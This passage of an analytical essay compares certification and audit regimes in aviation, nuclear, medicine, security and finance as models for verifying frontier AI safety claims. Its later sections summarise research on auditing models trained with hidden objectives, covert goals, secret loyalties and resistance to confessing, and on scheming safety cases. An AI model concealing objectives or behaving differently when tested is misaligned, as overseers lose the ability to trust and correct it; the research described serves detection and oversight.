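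The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. This gives it grounds to refuse a design that meets every written requirement, but a compliance reviewer at an AI company has no similar grounds to refuse a system.

When a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that in the regulations. Engineers can apply this requirement because decades of earlier rules have established that level. A regulator writing special conditions for Model M would have no established level of safety to match.

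The FAA divides changes to an approved design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and the maker can make it under an agreed method without first sending the FAA any data. For a major change, the maker must show that the altered parts and the areas they affect still comply. The maker needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat almost the whole investigation. Makers can apply older versions of the rules to some changes if the FAA considers them insignificant. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Similarly, the long claim about Model M lapses when the filters change.

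For software, the FAA accepts evidence about how the developer worked in place of a measured failure rate. The usual standard is DO-178C, which assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst result of a failure. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 71 objectives in the standard, 43 of them about verification, with fewer to meet at the lower levels. At level A, the developer must test every decision in the code to show that each of its conditions can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might allow reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected it. Three tests would cover that decision: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

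The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one means of compliance, but not the only one. A developer who chooses the standard must follow it in all applicable respects and provide any of the supporting data on request. An older FAA order describes reviews at several stages, including development, verification and final certification, but the 2017 circular also allows for projects in which the FAA chooses not to take part in this liaison with the developer.

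Under the circular, a developer who modifies approved software should produce a change impact analysis, which sets out what changed, what else the change affects and what needs verifying again. Engineers can then reuse evidence that the change doesn't affect instead of testing everything again. This works because they can trace which parts of a conventional program depend on which others. The method might work for one of Model M's filters, but it would be much harder to apply to the model itself, because further training can adjust parameters throughout the network and nobody can yet trace how each adjustment affects behaviour.

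### Findings by the manufacturer's own staff

US law allows the FAA to delegate some certification work to private parties, including the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate depends on. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, authorised companies typically perform functions they would otherwise ask the agency to perform. A manufacturer may therefore employ the engineers who decide on the government's behalf whether its designs comply.

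The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* rules add safeguards to this arrangement. The company sets up an identifiable unit of at least two people, who may perform only the functions listed in an FAA-approved manual. The company must give them enough authority to do the work and keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting it. The unit can't issue a certificate until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. The FAA may inspect the unit's operations and records at any time and for any reason, and it may also end the arrangement for any reason.

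Delegation gives the work to people who know the design, which would be an attraction in AI, where much of the expertise is inside a few companies. But the employer, who has the strongest motive to interfere, is also responsible for preventing interference. Congress tightened the rules after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* now governs the approval of unit members whom aircraft designers have selected since January 2022. An AI regulator could copy the safeguards fairly easily, but it would find it harder to copy the FAA's ability to withdraw a finding, because it would need its own engineers who can tell when to do so.

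### Reactors and oil platforms

British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil ask operators to write their own safety arguments. The offshore duty dates from the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, which killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the fire probably began with a leak from a pump that was out of service for maintenance. Workers had removed the pump's safety valve, and the night shift tried to start the pump without knowing this.

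Offshore installations at the time needed a certificate of fitness, which an appointed body issued after surveying the structure and equipment. Such a survey could not show whether one shift reliably told the next about a missing valve. Cullen also found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. In his 1990 report, he made 106 recommendations. The best known was that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. He also wanted oversight to move from the Department of Energy, which both promoted oil production and regulated safety, to the Health and Safety Executive.

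Britain introduced the duty to prepare a safety case for offshore installations in 1992. Under the current rules, the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2015, the operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it has controlled them. It must also show that its management system is adequate and arrange for independent specialists to verify the equipment on which safety depends. It may not operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case. If there is a material change, the operator must revise the case and have it accepted again. It must also review the whole case at least every five years.

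The standard conditions of a nuclear site licence require operators to produce safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning. Operators must grade each proposed modification by its importance for safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require them to get its agreement before work starts. The regulator can also refuse consent to restart a reactor after a maintenance shutdown.

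Acceptance depends on whether the operator has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

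Suppose that a fire wall would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, on a platform with 20 years left to run. On average it would prevent 0.09 deaths. If the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit comes to £180,000. An operator could not refuse the wall merely because it cost £300,000. If it cost £20 million, the operator probably could. (The law sets no exact ratio.)

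This test would determine whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough, which the claim about Model M leaves open. The regulator would ask which further safeguards the developer could add and whether their cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm they would prevent. The answer depends on how likely a successful attempt is to lead to an attack and how many people the attack would kill. Estimates of either could differ by orders of magnitude, whereas a platform operator at least knows how many people are on board.

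Judging a safety case takes skill, and an approved one can be wrong, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A safety case regime adds the power to refuse approval, which an audit alone does not provide.

### The case for explicit software claims

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report by a US expert committee, proposed much the same for software. The committee asked developers to state explicitly which properties a system has, how dependable each one is and what these claims assume about the system's environment, then to assemble evidence into a "dependability case" for outsiders to review. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it.

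The committee objected that under standards like DO-178, developers could follow the prescribed process and then claim dependability without direct evidence about the product. It contrasted this with "goal-based" assurance, in which the parties first agree on a goal, such as ensuring that a radiotherapy machine does not harm people. The developer then makes a specific claim, perhaps that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity, and supports it with evidence, such as tests of a mechanical interlock.

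An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows why the choice of claim matters. The software of an Airbus A320 disabled reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The aircraft landed in heavy wind and slid on water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification. Reverse thrust needed to be disabled only in the air, but the specification ensured this only if an aircraft on the ground always had both sides compressed. Model M's developer could make the same mistake by claiming that the filters block every prompt on a list, when the public cares whether a novice gets closer to a weapon.

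A system can also become undependable without any change to its code. The committee imagined a protection system that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and is expected to face ten demands a year, which means at most one failure a century. If the plant turns out to make 1,000 demands a year, the same system fails about once a year. The committee wanted operators in that situation to take the system out of service or protect it some other way until someone had re-examined the case. Demands on a popular AI product can also grow a hundredfold or more.

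The committee wrote, "A modified system is a new system". The developer should re-examine the evidence after each change and replace whatever is no longer convincing, although ideally most of the case would still hold.

According to the National Academies summary of the study, certification should rest on inspection and analysis of the claim and its evidence, and the choice of scheme should depend on the circumstances. The committee wanted it to be clear who would answer for a failure, and thought nobody should call software dependable if its supplier disclaimed responsibility for its claims. It found that the certification schemes of the day had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive, but it did not argue against certification itself.

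The committee could not show that its own approach worked better. It complained repeatedly about the lack of data on software failures and on the benefits of development methods and certification schemes. Avionics software had an excellent record under the kind of process standard the committee criticised. The committee attributed much of that record to the industry's safety culture, and suggested that the standard's main benefit might be the culture it induced. That is plausible, but a defender of process standards could reply that a good standard should induce such a culture.

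### Medical devices

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new device in the highest class generally needs premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker must submit scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. FDA staff review the evidence themselves, and can refuse approval or grant it on condition that the maker carries out further studies after release. If the maker later makes changes that affect safety or effectiveness, the FDA must approve a supplement to the original application.

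Far more devices reach the market through section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA then clears the device for sale. Clearance is a weaker finding than approval because it largely assumes that the predicate is safe.

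This would suit AI developers, who release models in series and could compare version 3.3 of Model M with version 3.2. But a predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. If each new version were 5% riskier than the last and evaluators could not detect the difference, the tenth successor would be 63% riskier than the original, even though no comparison had found an increase in risk. Checking each version against a fixed limit on risk would eventually reveal the drift. Someone would still have to approve the first model in the series on direct evidence.

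The United States has also adapted its rules to software that changes often. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan is a practical way to deal with configuration drift, but it covers only changes that the maker can foresee. An AI developer could specify in advance how it will test a stricter filter, but not how it will test a capability that nobody expected the next model to have.

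In the European Union, national authorities designate private notified bodies to assess medical devices, rather than reviewing most devices themselves. The maker chooses a notified body and pays its fees. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical files, looking more closely at riskier devices. It can issue a certificate for up to five years, during which it must carry out surveillance audits, some of them unannounced. Once the maker has the certificate, it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The maker must send the notified body its plans for any substantial changes before making them. For most of the lowest-risk devices, the maker can sign the declaration without involving a notified body.

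European hospitals rely on a private assessor chosen by the medical device's maker, whereas American hospitals rely on a public agency. Europe can draw on more assessors, but they compete for business from the companies they judge.

### Security products

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of information technology, comes closest to certifying an auditable claim. The vendor writes a "security target" that identifies the exact product and version, lists the threats the product should resist, states assumptions about its surroundings and specifies its security functions. The security target may adopt a "protection profile", a set of requirements that a government or user group has written for a type of product, such as firewalls. A laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national body issues the certificate. In the United States, the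 National Information Assurance Partnership licenses the laboratories, according to the National Academies summary.

The certificate may also include an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product and how its makers built it, not how secure it is. A product with modest claims can therefore earn a higher level than one with ambitious claims if it is evaluated more thoroughly.

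Microsoft obtained a certificate at level 4 for Windows 2000 in 2002. The protection profile behind it assumed non-hostile, well-managed users and offered protection against casual or accidental attempts to breach security. Most computers running Windows were connected to the internet, which exposed them to many people who did not fit this description. The certificate was accurate, and anyone could read the assumption in the published documents, but a buyer who looked only at the level would have missed it.

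The certificate covers one version in one configuration, so it may no longer apply once an administrator installs a security update. The vendor can ask for a maintenance report if the change is minor, or a new evaluation if it is major. In the meantime, the customer must choose between the evaluated version, which has a known vulnerability, and the patched version, which has not been evaluated. Model M's users would face the same choice each time its developer patched a filter against a new jailbreak.

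### Company accounts

A company's management prepares its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. The auditor does not certify that the business is sound. A company that loses a billion dollars and reports the loss correctly can receive a clean opinion. (The auditor does have to say so if there is substantial doubt that the company can survive the next year or so.)

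After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors of large listed companies must now also give an opinion on whether the companies' internal controls over financial reporting are effective enough to prevent or detect a material error. These controls include rules on who may approve a payment and who reconciles the accounts. Someone auditing an AI developer might similarly examine the steps between a model's test results and the public safety report, checking for instance whether a product manager could leave out a bad result without anyone noticing.

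The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Firms that audit listed companies must register with it. It sets auditing standards, can fine or bar auditors, and inspects their work by reviewing the files of selected audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms with listed clients at least once every three years. In any private scheme, clients can see an auditor's fee and conclusion but not the quality of the work, and the PCAOB's inspections address this weakness. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that could revoke accreditation, with standards subject to government approval.

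Some of what makes financial audits possible would be hard to reproduce for AI. Accountants share detailed rules for recording a sale or valuing a debt, and auditors can check many entries against the records of banks and customers. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure how much a model helps users do dangerous things, and no outside record to compare with the developer's logs. Financial statements also mainly describe the past, while the important part of a safety claim is a prediction.

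Finance has a useful rule for conclusions that turn out to be wrong. When a listed US company concludes that investors should no longer rely on financial statements it has issued, it must announce this within four business days. A similar rule would require a developer to publicly withdraw the claim about Model M once it learned of a method that defeats the filters, rather than wait for the next report.

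### Public and private checkers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who carries out audits in nine regimes, eight of them American. It divided an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge the auditors. Private firms also do most of the auditing of listed companies' annual reports. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the operator's own staff both collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it.

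Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when failures could badly harm outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, when checking was expensive and when the auditor would see sensitive information. They also did more in industries with few companies, because a small public staff can keep up with those, whereas no agency could examine every radio device on sale.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to frontier AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's internals or to sensitive information. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a developer's governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for their share of the work.

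The evidence for this division of labour is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the regimes works. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. Their measures of the industry are also rough. For example, they use the length of ISO standards and the share still in draft to represent how uncertain an industry's risks are. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors from those of political history. Another difficulty is that "public" involvement in aviation includes findings that a manufacturer's employees make on the government's behalf.

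Even so, there is a good argument, independent of the nine cases, for government involvement in some tests. The full results of a test for biological weapons risk could help an attacker, and a government can draw on classified knowledge and security clearances that most private auditors lack.

### Conditions that made certification workable

Certification is easiest when the design is stable, engineers know how it can fail, the certificate covers a defined use, and someone records failures. The regimes above meet these conditions to different degrees, and frontier AI fully meets none of them.

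Aviation has the best incident data. For twin-engine airliners that may fly more than three hours from a suitable airport, federal rules set a ceiling of one engine shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. To use such a figure, the industry must agree on what counts as a shutdown, record each one and know how many hours the engines ran. Frontier AI developers can count requests, but there is no agreed definition of a failure, and a novice who got meaningful help from Model M would be unlikely to report it. The National Research Council's complaint about missing data shows that regulators have certified ordinary software without such data, though they had less basis for judging whether their certificates worked.

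How much a system changes after assessment is partly its operator's choice. Oil platforms differ from one another, but a safety case can cover each one as long as the platform in service matches the one in the case. An AI developer could likewise freeze a version with its filters and tools, and submit changes for approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that configuration drift can currently make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. However, a strict freeze would delay repairs to newly discovered weaknesses.

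Frontier AI partly meets the condition on failure modes. Evaluators know many ways in which models fail, including jailbreaks, false statements and the exploitation of tests, but they have no good reason to think the list is complete. Engineers who test a steel beam at a few loads can infer how it will behave at the loads in between. The National Research Council pointed out that this kind of inference is rarely possible for software. It is even harder for language models, because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

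Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the defined-use condition when a company builds a narrow product on a general model. For example, a certifier could examine a fixed version of a product that drafts hospital discharge letters, with doctors checking every letter, and could state what counts as a serious error. But the underlying model has, as Stein and colleagues put it, an indefinite number of potential uses. The hospital product's certificate would not show whether the same model, in a public chat product, helps a novice develop a weapon.

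## Experiments on auditors and inspections

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes but did not measure whether any of them worked. Testing whether auditors report the truth requires an independent second check of the same thing. This is feasible for pollution because a second team can return to the same chimney a few days later and take another sample. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that used such checks, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

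### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

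Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors could not have been taking all the samples for 24,000 rupees.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors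 received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so the two systems could be compared. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Within the legal limit | Between 75% and 100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, auditors' readings | 85% | 37% |
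| Old system, repeat readings | 56% | 10% |
| New system, auditors' readings | 67% | 18% |
| New system, repeat readings | 62% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the colleges found. The new system cut this gap by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a reading that passed had a 66% chance of truly being within the limit under the old system and a 92% chance under the new one.

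The readings for airborne particles are the most suspicious. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings did. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up numbers that showed compliance without attracting attention, because writing down a figure just under the limit costs less than measuring a clean chimney.

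Advance notice, a more innocent explanation, could account for only part of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, much as a language model might behave better when it recognises a test. But plants in the new system had the same notice, and their gap was far smaller.

The improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system.

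### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

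The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the heaviest polluters made the cuts. They had the most reason to, since they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% above it, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

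The Gujarat experiment is evidence for honest audits combined with a numerical limit and a regulator willing to enforce it. About one plant in ten had lost its electricity or water at least once in the year before the experiment.

The experiment cannot show which parts of the new system mattered, because every plant in the system got all of them. One clue is that the pollution auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. But the researchers introduced this pay for every auditor in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

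Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody repeats their readings, they can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their readings are repeated. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement. The economic reasoning is convincing, but a legislator who required AI developers to pay auditors through a central pool, and changed nothing else, would be relying on a reform that the experiment did not test.

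### Inspections without a certificate

Regulators can also inspect firms themselves without issuing certificates. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 51%). The researchers found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales or firm survival.

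Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that the effect lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. He explained that the team used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make a firm keep fuller records, which can make a successful inspection look like a rise in injuries. The same problem will arise in AI if auditors persuade a developer to log incidents properly, because recorded incidents may rise even as the product gets safer.

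Levine told Congress that the study resembled a clinical trial. A review by the US Department of Labor was more cautious. The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The department classed the design as nonexperimental and the evidence of cause and effect as moderate, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

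A later study of the federal inspection programme used a true lottery and a much larger sample of 13,251 workplaces. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces selected by lottery had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, with an estimated 4% reduction in injuries there. That estimate does not adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that inspectors visited later.

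*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found a larger effect for the same programme, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. It also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected inspections to help most. Together, the studies make it likely that inspections reduce injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

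These inspectors enforced existing safety rules, so the results do not show what checking achieves where there are no rules. A similar study of frontier AI would be hard to run. Thirteen thousand workplaces, each with a count of injuries, were barely enough to detect an effect of a few percent. Homewood and colleagues counted only twelve companies with safety frameworks in 2025, and nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm their models cause.

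### Auditors who believe they are being fair

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied bias that people may not notice in themselves, unlike the deliberate invention of a pollution reading. The researchers gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five problems that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors read that the company described in the problems had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it.

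Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. No money was at stake, and nobody asked the auditors to justify their answers. They had reasons to watch for bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, because the problems had no agreed answer.

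In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues put members of the public in groups of four. Two people negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an agent who advised on its value. Each agent then gave the researchers a private estimate and earned extra money if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents thought their roles had shifted their estimates, but the shifts they reported explained only about $1 million of the $7.8 million difference.

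Changing how agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee favoured their clients. In the last experiment, every agent received a flat fee and some never met their clients, but the two sides still differed. Agents in a negotiation are more openly partisan than auditors, so the bias in an audit is probably smaller than in these experiments. Still, the results suggest that paying AI auditors a flat fee would not be enough to prevent bias if they still thought of the developer as their client.

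For Model M, such bias would do the most damage in grading, where someone has to judge whether a half-useful answer counts as "meaningful help". Reasonable assurance might already require the auditor's specialists to grade transcripts without seeing the developer's grades, but this might not remove the bias. In the first experiment, some of the auditors had to decide on the right accounting before they assessed the company's version, and this made no significant difference to their approvals or to the bias. A better precaution might be to keep graders from knowing which company's model they are grading, although the transcripts may reveal it.

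### Reviewers of safety arguments

Honest experts may still miss the flaws in a safety case. One way to test this would be to plant known errors in a set of safety arguments and count how many reviewers find, but there does not seem to be a published experiment of this kind with human reviewers. The nearest is a test of software that writes peer reviews. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), researchers altered papers so that their logic no longer held, then checked whether the automatic reviews changed accordingly. The software failed to detect the faulty logic. More recent models may do better, but a developer who wants to use one to check a safety case should test it this way first.

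The best evidence on human reviewers is a case study, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). It describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

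The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four months of one person's work in total. They praised the argument for being unusually explicit, but found that it did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included tools and memory. It covered "internal deployment" but left unclear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The long claim about Model M is meant to avoid this kind of vagueness.

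Their most serious objection was to the first step. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this and offered two counterexamples in which the damage required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after deploying faulty code.

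The CrowdStrike example is good evidence that a single change, accepted in the normal way, can cause enormous damage. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could get a deliberately harmful change past a reviewer who was looking for one. But DeepMind's argument needed a reason to think this would be hard, and the reviewers were right to ask for it.

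The case study shows that outsiders can find important gaps in a published safety argument, even with little help from the developer. It does not show how many they missed, because that would require someone to know in advance where the flaws were.

### Finding a hidden objective

AI researchers can test auditors by training a known flaw into a model and asking the auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The model learned to do whatever it predicted the automated graders in its training would reward, including things they rewarded by mistake. The researchers then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams had the model's weights (its parameters) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts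 and read its replies, did not find it.

The fourth team could have honestly reported finding no hidden objective, and a reader could not have told from the report that the model had one. The experiment illustrates why auditability requires access, since all four teams examined a model with a hidden objective but only three were in a position to discover it. However, four teams is a small sample, and the teams may have differed in skill. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The package of reforms in Gujarat presents the same difficulty.

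In *AuditBench*, a later and larger experiment, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

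Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of human teams. It was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, so they could compare kinds of access far more precisely than was possible with four teams.

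The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. One tool, which adjusted the model's internal state to make it more honest, reduced success to 22% overall.

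Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A law that gives auditors access to a model's internals could therefore achieve little unless auditors also have the skill and time to use that access.

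These results do not contradict the 2025 experiment. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, which three of the four human teams had. Although the best tool does not examine the model's internals, it needs access that an ordinary chat product does not provide. A law could give auditors this access without requiring developers to hand over the weights.

The success rates also give a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should reduce suspicion. An assessor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour should lower that estimate to about 6.7% if the investigator finds nothing through the chat interface, and to about 4.5% if it finds nothing with the best tool. These figures assume that the investigator never raises a false alarm. The experiment could not test this assumption, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator was told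 so. Auditors of a commercial model would not know whether there was anything to find.

### Measuring auditors when the truth is unknown

The Gujarat reforms would carry over best to the parts of a safety claim that someone can check twice. A second laboratory could rerun 600 of the 3,000 scripts, chosen at random, against the same version of Model M with the same filters. Individual results would vary because language models can answer the same prompt differently, but a large difference in the failure rate would expose a false report. The developer would have to keep the old version available, which is easier than keeping a river in the same condition between two pollution tests.

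Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and few auditors qualified to examine them. An auditor would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, such as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. But an auditor who spends years with one developer may come to think of it as a client, the attitude that biased judgement in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

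Nobody can check by measuring again whether real novices will do no better than the scripts, or whether the model has no hidden objective. Checkers can't be paid for accuracy if nobody knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the checker secretly changes something at random and sees whether the checker reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat because they could measure pollution again.

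AI regulators could test auditors by giving them a mixture of ordinary models and models with planted behaviours, without revealing which were which. They could then pay or accredit the auditors according to how many planted behaviours they found and how many false alarms they raised. Regulators would have to keep making new models, since Sheshadri and colleagues have published theirs.

The scores would depend heavily on how the regulator planted the behaviour. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 87% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It did little better than the chat interface on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour. Auditors could also learn to catch the regulator's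 planted models without getting better at finding accidental objectives.

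## How certificates and audits have performed outside AI

Planted cases can test a certification programme as well as an individual auditor. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported such a test in *Energy Star Program* (2010). GAO tested Energy Star, a government label for products that use less energy than comparable ones.

### Invented products with a real label

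GAO's investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 nonexistent products that met the energy requirements on paper. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials thought probably nobody had read the description, because the online system called for a human review only when the efficiency figures looked unusual. Another was an air cleaner, shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. A dehumidifier did prompt a question, because the fake company claimed it was 20% more efficient than the best similar product on the list. The company confirmed the figure by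 email, and Energy Star approved the dehumidifier.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Sorting GAO's list by that requirement gives these results:

| | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
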